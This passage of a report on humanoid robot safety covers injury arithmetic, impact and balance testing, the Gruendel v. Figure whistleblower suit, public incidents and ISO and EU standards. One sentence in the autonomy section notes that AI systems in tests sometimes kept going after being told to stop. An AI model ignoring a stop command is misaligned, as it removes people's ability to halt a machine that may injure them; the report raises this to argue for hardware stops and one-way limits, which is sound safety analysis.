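Suppose one mistake in 100 involves something dangerous, one in ten of those puts someone at risk, and one in 20 of the mistakes that put someone at risk causes an injury. The robot would then make a mistake with something dangerous once a day, put someone at risk every ten days and injure someone every 200 days. A fleet of 20,000 would injure 100 people a day. To reduce this to one injury per robot every ten years through reliability alone, the maker would have to raise reliability from 99% to about 99.95%.

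These fractions are guesses, but the calculation shows that a maker has several ways to reduce injuries. Removing nine tenths of the dangerous objects from the robot's work would reduce injuries as much as raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9%, and the maker could do it sooner. The calculation may be too optimistic, because a robot is more likely to fumble in unfamiliar situations, such as when a toddler pulls at its leg. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that testers should report rare events separately, since one unexplained lunge can matter more than many normal trials.

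The 100 mistakes also don't include errors of judgement. If a robot fetches the wrong bottle but opens it and counts out the tablets correctly, the error isn't counted, because the robot made no mistake in its movements.

An AI that checks every movement could catch some of these errors, but it would also raise false alarms. If ten of the 10,000 movements are dangerous and the checker is right 92% of the time, it misses about one dangerous movement and blocks about 800 safe ones. That is more than one needless stop a minute over an eight-hour day, so few owners would leave the checker on.

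### Better AI as a safeguard and a hazard

Better AI makes some of these accidents less likely. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that can stop a humanoid when a person is nearby and let it resume once the area is clear. That would help on the landing and perhaps in the kitchen. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-6 Astra caused harm about a fifth as often as the weaker GPT-6 Luna, partly because Luna moved the arm unsteadily and knocked things over. A more capable model could also learn to hand over a knife handle-first and let go only once the person is holding it.

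But the same progress makes a robot better at carrying out a dangerous task. Leet and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary handling tasks, yet both accepted the burner, toaster and battery instructions almost every time. A clumsy robot that accepts a dangerous instruction may fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the can on the way to the burner.

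Makers also use better AI to give robots more tasks. Parada describes a humanoid that can walk, crouch and stretch to tidy a cluttered room, and hands that can tie knots and seal plastic bags. Each new task brings the robot into contact with objects that safety tests may not have covered. Autonomy also removes the remote operator, who costs money and slows the robot down, but who may have been the only one able to recognize a hazard such as a can on a burner.

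People may also find a more autonomous robot's behaviour harder to understand. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being careful, giving way, changing its plan or failing. Someone at the top of the stairs has to guess which, and a robot that suddenly replans may step towards them just after it seemed to be waiting. In tests, AI systems have sometimes carried on after someone told them to stop, which is another reason for a stop command to act directly on the motors.

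A maker could apply a one-way cap here too, letting the AI tighten the robot's limits but never loosen them. For example, the AI could slow the robot near a child, while a separate controller held the overall speed cap whatever the AI decided. If the AI missed the child, the robot would be no more dangerous than it would be without the AI. This works for speed and force, which can be capped, but it doesn't help with the pills. For those, the maker would need a locked box that the robot can't open, or a person who checks every dose.

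## Tests and incident records

Most of the figures behind safety claims for humanoid robots come from the companies that sell the robots. Outsiders can check these claims by testing the robots or by looking at what has happened to people near robots already in use.

To test a software limit on the speed of a robot's hand, someone has to command the hand to exceed it, for example by moving at 2 m/s, and measure its speed with cameras that don't depend on the robot's own sensors. Watching the robot work isn't enough, because if its hand moves at 0.4 m/s, the limit may have held it there, or the task may not have needed anything faster. The tester should also repeat the test with a sensor unplugged and with the main computer frozen, because people need the limit most when something else has gone wrong.

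### Force and pressure gauges

A contact gauge imitates a body part. It has a plate on a spring with a force sensor behind it, and a rubber layer in place of skin and flesh. The tester chooses a spring whose stiffness matches the body part, for example 25 N/mm for the chest or 75 N/mm for the face, and lays pressure-sensitive film over the rubber. The robot hits the gauge or squeezes it against a surface. The sensor records the force over time, and the film shows where the pressure was highest.

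Testers treat the first half second of contact as a blow and any force after that as a squeeze. The robot passes if force and pressure both stay under the limits for the body part being tested. A chest reading that peaks at 250 N and settles at 120 N passes on force, since ISO's limits are 280 N for a blow and 140 N for a squeeze. If the reading settled at 160 N, the robot would fail even though the blow was within its limit.

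A gauge fixed to a wall or table can't recoil as a person can, so the two-mass model treats the person's mass as infinite. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kg would produce a reading 17% higher than the force on a free chest, about twice the force on a free face and nearly three times the force on a free forearm. These errors make the test more cautious, and the fixed gauge is the right model for a trapped body part.

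The sensor also has to be fast. The hard blows in the DLR crash tests lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds, so a sensor that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds could miss the peak.

A humanoid should stand unsupported during the test. If the tester bolts the robot's hips to a frame, the result won't show how the balance controller responds to contact, such as by stepping forward and pushing harder.

The biggest gap is in choosing which contacts to measure. With a factory arm that repeats one program, the tester can find the few points where it might hit someone and measure those. A humanoid running a learned policy has no short list of contact points. Testing ten points on the robot in 20 postures against 29 places on the human body, with three repeats of each, would take 17,400 measurements, or 1,450 hours at five minutes each. Testers therefore have to pick the contacts they expect to be worst,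 and they may guess wrong.

### Dummy heads

For harder blows, testers use a dummy head with accelerometers inside and sometimes force sensors in the neck. They calculate the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from the acceleration and compare it with a chosen limit, such as the 250 that 1X claims for NEO.

The result depends heavily on the test speed. If the contact behaves like a spring, the impact lasts equally long at any speed and the acceleration rises in proportion to the speed, so HIC rises with the speed to the power 2.5. When the speed of DLR's heaviest robot rose from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s, its measured score rose from 135 to 246, a factor of 1.82, close to the predicted 1.84. By this rule, a maker who tests at half the robot's top speed would get less than a fifth of the full-speed score.

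The head injury criterion (HIC) can be low even when a cheekbone breaks, so the tester also has to measure the force on the face. Crash-test dummies also come in children's sizes, which would be better than an adult head for testing a robot sold to families.

### Push and fall rigs

A push rig gives a robot a known shove, often with a swinging weight. A 10 kg weight that swings down through 0.8 m hits the robot at 4 m/s. It delivers 40 N·s if it stops dead and 80 N·s if it bounces straight back at the same speed, so the tester has to record its speed both before and after the blow. The tester should also record whether the robot stays up, how many steps it takes and how far it travels, because a robot that keeps its balance can still hurt someone by stepping on their foot as it recovers.

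If the maker claims that the robot stays up after every shove of up to 40 N·s, its tests support that claim only for the directions, floors, loads and moments in the stride that they covered. The simulated walking tests showed that a sideways push at a bad moment can topple a robot that survives a forward push three times as strong.

In a fall test, the tester cuts the power at different points in the robot's movement and lets the robot drop onto a floor or dummy fitted with sensors. A safety rope would spoil the result, so each trial may damage an expensive machine. This may partly explain why so much published research concerns damage to the robot. A useful test of the risk to bystanders would record which part of the robot hits the dummy, how hard it hits, and how much of the robot's weight stays on the dummy afterwards.

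Bowen Weng, a roboticist at Iowa State University, studies how to make stability tests trustworthy. His laboratory has two humanoids, one about 6 ft tall and the other about as tall as a ten-year-old. According to the university's *The value of physical intelligence*, he co-wrote a 2025 paper that proposes an algorithm for accelerated testing and uses it to assess the risk that a robot loses its balance after a frontal impact.

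Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions in which failures are likely. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shoves a robot receives in daily life is stronger than 40 N·s, and the robot falls after 10% of those but never after a weaker one. It then falls once in 10,000 shoves, so a tester who imitated daily life would need tens of thousands of shoves to see a few falls. With only strong shoves, the tester would see about ten falls in 100. Multiplying that 10% by one in 1,000 gives the rate for daily life.

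The shortcut fails if a weaker shove can also topple the robot, or if strong shoves are more common than the tester assumed. Two laboratories that make different choices may also get different results for the same robot. Weng and his co-authors wanted a repeatable, reliable algorithm, and he says theirs works with high probability. He describes its effect on safety as indirect because it improves the test without changing the robot.

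Weng also studied commercial four-legged robots standing on moving ground, with researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Purdue University. The robots did well overall but had trouble positioning their bodies accurately when the ground moved vigorously. A humanoid on a bus or a ship would face similar motion while balancing on two legs instead of four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since funded Weng to develop standard tests of legged robots' stability. He thinks there "isn't nearly enough effort" going into achieving these advances safely.

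### Repeated trials of a learned policy

A learned policy can behave differently each time, so one successful run proves little. The tester has to repeat the task many times and record the software version, starting conditions and outcome of every run, including those stopped early. The tester should also fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance, so that a maker can't keep testing until the robot passes by chance.

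The Noetix E1 failed 2 of its 100 trials on stairs and other obstacles, but its true failure rate could be well above 2%. A robot with a true failure rate of 6% would do at least as well in about one of every 20 such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The trials also cover only the situations the testers set up. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished demonstrations have the same limit, because they show what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not in rare, confusing ones. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who describes a home with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass wants companies to show that they learn from every failure, and he thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind makers of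 self-driving cars in collecting the data for this. His company sells data services, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the conditions he describes are common in homes.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Companies rarely publish the results of tests that go badly. A lawsuit against Figure, an American robot maker, gives a partial view of what the company may have found in its tests.

Robert Gruendel joined Figure in autumn 2024 and became its head of product safety. He was a safety engineer with more than 20 years of experience and had worked at Amazon. Figure fired him on 2 September 2025. He sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

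In his complaint, Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts that the only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's first safety plan, but he says they disliked written product requirements.

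In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a plan and held a meeting about it, but that Adcock skipped the meeting and then ignored a shorter version of the plan. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel's safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly. Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan that helped persuade them to invest, and that Edelberg then gutted it. Gruendel warned the company's leaders that this could look fraudulent.

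In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02, the company's second-generation humanoid. The complaint says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces twenty times higher than the pain threshold. Gruendel estimated that the forces were more than twice those needed to fracture an adult skull.

He says he told Adcock in a message that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and got no reply. He then told Edelberg that Figure had to move its staff away from the robots immediately. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in the stainless-steel door. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) reports that on another occasion a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

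Gruendel tried to get a certified emergency stop for the robots. He says Figure cooperated and then dropped the certification. In August he discovered that the company had removed a physical safety feature. He alleges it did so because Edelberg didn't like how the feature looked.

Figure denies the allegations. Its spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were falsehoods that it would "thoroughly discredit in court". But according to the complaint, the company gave him a $10,000 raise and a positive review in late July, then cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him five weeks later. The raise makes Figure's explanation harder to accept, though an employer can change its mind about someone in five weeks. Figure could also point to Gruendel's LinkedIn post of 30 June, in which, as Kalil notes, he praised the company's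 "safety-forward approach" to product development and its battery.

*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, explains Gruendel's legal claims. Gruendel relies on two sections of California's Labor Code and on a common-law rule against firing people for upholding important public interests. One section presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel is seeking lost wages, damages and a jury trial.

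Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case in 2025. As of late 2026, the press does not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement, and no court seems to have tested either side's account.

A verdict might not settle how hard the robot hits. One of the Labor Code sections protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, so Gruendel could win even if his skull estimate was wrong. Figure could win by showing that it fired him for another reason, even if the estimate was right.

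### Checking the skull estimate

The two force figures in the complaint are hard to reconcile. Twenty times ISO's 130 N limit for the forehead is 2,600 N, but twice the fracture force would be about 6,600 N. That estimate is based on cadaver tests in which 37 joules broke a forehead, which corresponds to about 3,300 N at the stiffness ISO uses for the skull.

Gruendel may have used a higher pain threshold, such as ISO's 440 N limit for a brief blow to the thigh, or a lower fracture force for a thinner part of the skull. The difference matters for judging the robot because, in the two-mass model, a hand with an effective mass of 4 kg would have to hit a free head at about 5 m/s to produce 2,600 N, but at about 12 m/s to produce 6,600 N. Both blows would be dangerous, since even 2,600 N is 40 times ISO's limit for the face.

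The damage to the refrigerator doesn't help much in estimating the robot's force, because a hard corner can gash a door's thin steel skin with modest force, and the depth of the gash depends on the shape of the hand and what lies behind the steel. The incident is better evidence about how well the robot's movements were controlled. If the account is accurate, nothing in the robot's software or electronics stopped a faulty movement before the hand reached the door, and the employee escaped by luck.

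An outside engineer checking Gruendel's estimate would need the hand's speed and effective mass, the type of gauge, the body part the gauge imitated and the full record of force over time. Figure has all of this if the tests took place as he describes, but its customers may not. Landymore reports that Figure 02 robots had just finished 11 months on a BMW assembly line in the United States when Gruendel sued, so the robots were probably working there when he ran his tests. It isn't clear whether BMW ever saw the results.

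Private tests can make a robot safer if the company acts on them, but they also let the company choose which results to publish, and a company raising money has good reason to withhold bad ones. Figure was valued at $39 billion that September. An independent laboratory could repeat the impact test in a few days. If it published the set-up with the result, Figure could show that Gruendel was wrong without waiting for a trial.

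### Incidents in public

Mint reported in mid-2026 on two public accidents involving humanoid robots. One danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China.

A robot that keeps dancing when the people around it want it to stop has no effective stop control. It may have no stop button, the button may be on its back, or the staff may not know about it. Caps on speed and force would make the robot less dangerous but wouldn't stop it. Restaurants also need to limit where a humanoid can operate. It should have clear floor around it when it swings its arms, and the 3 m that Brooks recommends would take up a large part of many dining rooms.

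The kicked child was within reach of the robot's legs, so the most obvious missing limit was a barrier or a minimum distance for the audience. Either the robot failed to detect the child in time, or nobody had set it to stop for people. A cap on leg speed would have softened the kick, but a humanoid needs fast legs for balance. A foot with an effective mass of 2 kg hitting an adult's chest at 3 m/s produces about 650 N, more than twice ISO's limit for a brief blow. A small child's chest would be at greater risk.

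The sprinting robots that crashed into an electrical box and a padded barrier in August 2026 lacked adequate braking, so safety depended on keeping the track clear. All of these incidents, including the alleged near misses at Figure, involved fast-moving robots with no reliable way to stop them, and none required a subtle error of judgement by the robot.

News reports are a poor sample of incidents, though. People film performances and races, but a bruised hand in a laboratory or a near miss in a factory gets no attention. Most of the industrial robot injuries in the United Auto Workers report involved a clamped body part. None of the humanoid incidents described here involved a clamped hand, but that may be only because fewer people have worked closely with humanoids or because such accidents don't make popular videos.

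### No known serious injuries

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no case of a humanoid seriously hurting or killing someone, according to Mint. That is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much time the robots have spent near people.

Suppose serious injuries happen at random at a rate of *r* per robot-year, where a robot-year is one robot in normal use near people for a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* robot-years is

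P(0) = e^(−rn).

If *r* is high enough to make this chance smaller than 5%, we can reject it with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound therefore follows the same rule as for software failures:

r < 3/n.

There is no good public count of robot-years near people, but shipments give a rough ceiling. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. If shipments grow by the same factor each year, about 14,300 shipped in 2025. If makers also spread each year's shipments evenly and every robot stays in service, then by mid-2026 the 2024 robots would have been in service for two years on average, the 2025 robots for one year, and the 41,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 for three months. That adds up to about 30,000 robot-years.

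The true exposure is much smaller. Most of Unitree's 2025 humanoids went to researchers and developers, and many research robots are switched off for most of the week. Others work with a trained handler beside them. The 65,000 hours logged by Agility's robots don't count as exposure because the robots were behind barriers.

| Share of the time spent in normal use near people | Robot-years | 95% upper bound per robot-year | Serious injuries a year this allows among a million robots |
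|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| A tenth | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A hundredth | 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

A tenth is probably generous. Even then, the record can't rule out 1,000 serious injuries a year from a million robots, the number Tesla designed its Fremont line to build annually. These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower, but the record is too short to tell.

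The bound also assumes that makers hear about every serious injury. If they hear about only half, the bound doubles. Makers may not learn what happens to a robot after they sell it, and if Gruendel is right, one of the best-funded companies had no system for recording incidents even among its own staff.

A longer record helps only if the robots stay similar, and they are getting bigger. Some now approach 200 lb (91 kg), according to Mint, and Digit 5 is heavier still. A record from small research robots under supervision is weak evidence of how safe heavy ones will be when working beside strangers. Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, and they will do so with almost no relevant injury record.

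Brad Porter, the founder of the robot maker Cobot, wants people to keep the risks in perspective. His company's robots have wheels, move at walking pace and don't have a crushing grip. His argument is fair for his own robots, because it depends on how they are built and their speed and grip force can be measured, but it doesn't apply to a two-legged robot that can run.

To show with 95% confidence that humanoids cause less than one serious injury per 100,000 robot-years, makers would need 300,000 robot-years near people without one. A million robots would reach that in under four months, but a million or more people would have been exposed to them before makers had that evidence. A first serious injury wouldn't prove that humanoids are dangerous. It would raise the 95% upper bound on the injury rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of robot-years.

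Near misses would give an answer sooner because they are more common. If a maker recorded 20 in 1,000 robot-years, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was between about 12 and 31 per 1,000. It would still have to estimate how many near misses end in an injury, but it could see within months whether an update had raised or lowered the near-miss rate. This would require someone to record every near miss, such as a robot punching a refrigerator, along with the robot's software version and the distance to the nearest person.

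## What standards and law require

Nobody has enough injury data to show that humanoids are safe, so safety rules depend on makers predicting, before they sell a robot, how it could hurt someone. Robot safety standards start from this prediction, which engineers call a risk assessment.

### How a risk assessment works

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, describes how to assess and reduce risk. The assessor first states what the machine is for, how people are likely to misuse it, where it will work and who will be near it. The assessor then lists the hazards and rates how badly each could injure someone and how likely that is. If a risk is too high, the maker reduces it, preferably by changing the design and otherwise with guards or warnings. The assessor then rates the risk again, and the process repeats until every remaining risk is acceptable.

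The ratings mean little without the stated use, because the same arm is much more dangerous with a welding torch than with a glue nozzle. ISO therefore divides the assessment of industrial robots into two steps. The manufacturer assesses the bare robot, which iTeh Standards' *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) describes as an incomplete machine. An integrator, the company that fits the tool and installs the robot, then assesses the finished application.

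A household humanoid has no integrator and no single use. If it can do 50 tasks in six rooms, around four kinds of people (a fit adult, a frail adult, a child and a visitor), the assessor has to consider 1,200 combinations of task, room and person, and each new task adds 24.

### From boxes to soup

Suppose a warehouse uses a humanoid to hand 5 kg boxes to a standing worker. The assessor scores severity from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death or permanent injury) and likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (expected), multiplies the two, and accepts any result up to 4. Companies use different scales, and the scores below are guesses.

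The maker later sends an update that lets the robot carry bowls of hot soup to workers in the canteen.

| Hazard | Boxes, at first | Measure | Boxes, with the measure | After the soup update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand hits someone | 2 × 3 = 6 | Hand speed capped at 0.5 m/s | 1 × 3 = 3 | Redo: diners are seated, so the hand can hit a face |
| The robot drops its load | 2 × 3 = 6 | Worker wears safety shoes | 1 × 3 = 3 | Redo: shoes don't stop soup |
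| The robot falls on someone | 4 × 2 = 8 | Worker stays behind a line and reaches across | 4 × 1 = 4 | Redo: the robot walks between the tables |
| Hot liquid scalds someone | Not present | None | Not present | New: rate it from the beginning |
| The battery catches fire while charging | 4 × 2 = 8 | Charger cuts out when the battery gets hot | 4 × 1 = 4 | Still valid |

The robot's motors, hands and battery are the same as before, yet only the battery rating survives.

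A speed cap on a robot's hand can become unsafe even if the hand moves exactly as it did before, because the hand may now hit a more vulnerable part of the body. With an effective mass of 15 kg, the robot can hit a standing worker's chest at up to 0.54 m/s without exceeding ISO's contact limits, so a cap of 0.5 m/s was enough. For a seated worker's face, the highest acceptable speed is 0.13 m/s, so the old cap is nearly four times too high.

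The assessor might score the new scald hazard 3 × 3 = 9. A locking lid on the bowl could reduce that to 3 × 1 = 3. The assessor also has to check whether the soup makes any existing safeguard dangerous. For example, dropping to its knees when someone comes close makes a robot safer if it is carrying a box, but if it is carrying an open bowl, it may pour soup over that person.

### Robots weak enough for ISO's Class I

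ISO updated ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 and created Class I for robots with very little capacity to hurt anyone. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three limits that a Class I robot has to meet. Its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, the reference point at the working end of its tool can't move faster than 0.25 m/s, and it can't press with more than 50 newtons. All other industrial robots are Class II.

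ISO requires a Class I robot to meet these limits at its maximum capability, without help from its safety functions, so the limits have to come from the hardware. A maker can't qualify a strong, fast robot for Class I by capping it in software. If a robot's hardware is weak enough to qualify, a software update won't change its class.

The 50 N limit is below the force at which people in the Mainz experiments began to feel pain, for every part of the body tested. But it limits how hard the robot can squeeze, and a blow can exert more force. If a 10 kg robot has an effective mass of 5 kg, the two-mass model gives about 105 N for a blow to the face at 0.25 m/s, compared with ISO's limit of 65 N. Such a blow would hurt, but 0.25 m/s is well below the speeds at which Haddadin and colleagues expected facial bones to break.

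ISO requires less reliability from a Class I robot's safety functions because less depends on them. It allows these functions to fail dangerously up to once in 100,000 hours. For Class II, the rate must now be below about one dangerous failure in 2.3 million hours (4.43 in 10 million). A fleet of 20,000 robots working eight hours a day could have nearly 600 such failures a year at the Class I rate and 26 at the Class II rate. Ferraro and colleagues warn integrators that a Class I robot may need better safety functions if its job is dangerous. If a tool's highly reliable stop function works only through the robot's less reliable one, the combination is no more reliable than the robot's stop function.

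No useful walking humanoid is likely to qualify for Class I. The 10 kg limit includes a mobile robot's base, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be in Class II. NEO would fail all three tests because it weighs 30 kg, its listed hand speed is 32 times the limit, and its arm is rated to hold about 80 N. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots anyway, because it excludes consumer products.

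### Standards for homes and for balance

ISO 13482 covers service robots, which work for people outside industry and medicine. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO says the replacement will cover personal and commercial robots and set requirements for physical contact with people. According to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. ISO hadn't published the standard by June 2026. Its summary of the revision doesn't mention active balance.

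ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains that existing standards aren't enough because the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry.

The new standard was a committee draft in June 2026, so national experts were still commenting on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and that they aimed to publish around May 2028. She called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

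Even when it is finished, ISO 25785-1 won't apply in homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and refers makers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, although a remotely operated humanoid falls just as hard when it loses power. It doesn't cover hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. Hot soup might count as a dangerous load, but this isn't clear from ISO's examples. A separate Part 2 will cover requirements for installing these robots in particular applications.

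An update can therefore change which standard applies. The soup robot might come under ISO 25785-1 in a canteen for warehouse staff and under ISO 13482 in one open to the public. ISO has also started a standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but still listed it as a working draft in June 2026.

### What the IEEE study group recommended

IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, set up a study group on humanoids. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller et al., 2025), concludes that extending existing requirements wouldn't be enough. It calls for an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. The average humanoid in the database it used weighs 66 kg, and the report warns that one that fails could trap a toddler or an older person underneath it.

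The group suggests classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, behaviour and application, and recommends against defining "humanoid". A definition based on arms, legs or a head would exclude robots that pose the same hazards, while one that accepted any human-like feature would be too broad to use.

It gives examples of how to score physical capabilities. For movement, a robot bolted to the floor is level 0, a mobile robot that stays upright without power is level 1, and one that has to balance is level 2. Level 3 robots also step or jump, and level 4 robots can grip their surroundings with the limbs they use to move, for instance by holding a handrail. A buyer who saw a level of 2 or more would know that the robot might fall when its power is cut. The behaviour scores would cover what the robot does when someone presses the emergency stop.

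This separation helps in tracking updates. The group notes that software alone could completely change a robot's behaviour, while its physical capabilities depend on the design. Learning to carry soup would change the robot's application but not its physical scores. But a software update might also change a physical score. A robot with suitable hands might move from level 3 to level 4 by learning to use a handrail, without any change to its hardware.

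The group calls stability the critical bottleneck and proposes a roadmap for measuring how well a robot keeps its balance and checking that it is safe. It suggests that ASTM, another standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. That division is sensible, but a robot can't fail a test that has no threshold, so the robots that perform worst could stay on sale until ISO sets the thresholds.

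The group wants guidance on human interaction that covers more than collisions. People may trust a lifelike robot too much, especially in care work. Future robots may also hold people deliberately, for example to help an older person out of bed, and existing rules for collaborative robots don't cover this. The group recommends consumer certification for household humanoids and new standards for those that care for people or work with children.

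### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. From January 2027, the EU will require machinery manufacturers to comply with the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). It applies directly in every member state and makes manufacturers responsible for assessing their products' risks.

Lawmakers wrote the regulation partly because the previous directive did not fully cover machines that learn. In its recitals, which explain the binding articles, they call for the risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees when it sells the machine, and risks that could appear later because the maker intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.

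An outside body has to check products in six higher-risk categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of this phrase. The phrase might cover only a system that keeps learning after sale, or also one that the maker retrains and replaces every month. Intertek thinks it covers much more than many technologists would assume.

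The category covers only machine learning that performs a safety function. If a simple separate controller enforces a humanoid's speed cap, the learned policy that moves the arm might not need an outside check. If the robot slows down only when a learned detector recognises a person, that detector performs a safety function and might need an outside check. This gives makers another reason to choose the simple controller.

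Household humanoids may fall outside the regulation. The European Parliament and Council exclude household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi. But they also expect makers to allow for the inexperience of consumers who might use a machine, so the regulation does cover some consumer machinery. A robot that does the laundry could plausibly count as an excluded appliance or as covered machinery. If it counts as an appliance, the rules on learning machines won't apply to it in the home, where humanoids are closest to children.

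The EU's AI Act was set to add its own requirements for machinery with high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves detailed requirements to the law for each sector. Makers of AI-enabled machinery should therefore no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

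The change removes duplicate paperwork, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that protection is supposed to remain equivalent. Makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until there are AI standards for machinery. Without such standards, they still have to assess the risks based on the current state of technology. Makers of walking industrial robots will probably be in a similar position for at least 16 months, from January 2027 until ISO 25785-1 appears.

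The Omnibus also narrows what the AI Act counts as a safety component. AI qualifies only if its purpose, as determined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count. By that wording, the control policy that moves a humanoid's arm isn't a safety component, even though it could make the arm hit someone.

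### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Its version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, a voluntary standard that A3 adapts from the ISO text (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Another US standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. Prather and Keller say a humanoid that moves like a person could fit one of its categories, but only in industry.

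Federal law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Makers of consumer products must report dangerous defects, and regulators can order recalls. But a company generally doesn't need government safety approval before it sells a household robot, so much of this protection works only after someone has noticed a danger.

Franklin told ZDNet Korea that standards aren't law, but that a company has to comply once its customers demand certification. This pressure works well when the customer is a carmaker with its own safety engineers. A family buying a robot has little bargaining power and may not know which certificate to ask for.

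China presented its first national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI in early 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users drew it up under an industry ministry committee. Its six parts range from computing and limbs to complete machines and applications, and one covers safety and ethics throughout a robot's life. A single system could make it easier to trace how a new motor or model affects the finished robot's safety. The announcement contains no numerical limits on force or speed and no statement on whether the safety rules are mandatory. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, so whichever limits it adopts will affect robots sold around the world.

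### Whether the rules can follow an update

The EU rules cover changes to a robot after sale more fully than other laws do. A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then reassess the machine's conformity. The definition includes digital changes, so a software update can qualify.

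Who must assess the risks of the soup update depends on whether the change was "planned". If the warehouse hired a programmer to add soup without the maker's involvement, it would have created a hazard that the maker didn't plan for. The warehouse would probably have to reassess the robot, unless the lid was too minor to count as a significant protective measure. If the maker wrote the update, the change was planned in the ordinary sense, but the maker's original risk assessment should have covered it only if the maker foresaw it when it sold the robot. Neither rule might cover an update that the maker thought of a year later. Regulators could close this gap by treating a change as unplanned unless the original assessment specifically covered it.

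They would also have to decide how specific a plan must be. A maker could write in its first assessment that the robot "will learn further household tasks". That phrase would cover almost every future update, though the maker would not have assessed the danger of any of them.

Owners can change their robots too. A family that teaches its robot to use the cooker may create a serious hazard, but it can hardly carry out a conformity assessment. The maker could block the robot from learning tasks that involve heat until the maker has assessed them.

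Improvements that nobody thinks of as new features are even harder to catch. An update might raise a robot's success rate at opening doors from 83% to 99% without adding anything to its list of tasks. If the assessor had rated the medicine cupboard low risk because the robot was unreliable at opening doors, that rating would no longer be valid. Makers could record the conditions each rating depends on, such as "hand speed below 0.5 m/s" or "cannot open doors". They would then test those conditions before releasing an update and redo only the ratings whose conditions had changed.

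Standards can't keep up by adding rules for each new ability. ISO 25785-1 takes three years to write, and a robot updated monthly would get 36 updates in that time. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is long enough for 60 updates. Sárosi also found that the use of key safety standards in current research lags behind technical advances. A standard can still set out how a maker has to test and approve each update, and that procedure could stay the same as the robot's abilities changed.

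### Fixed caps or an assessment of each use

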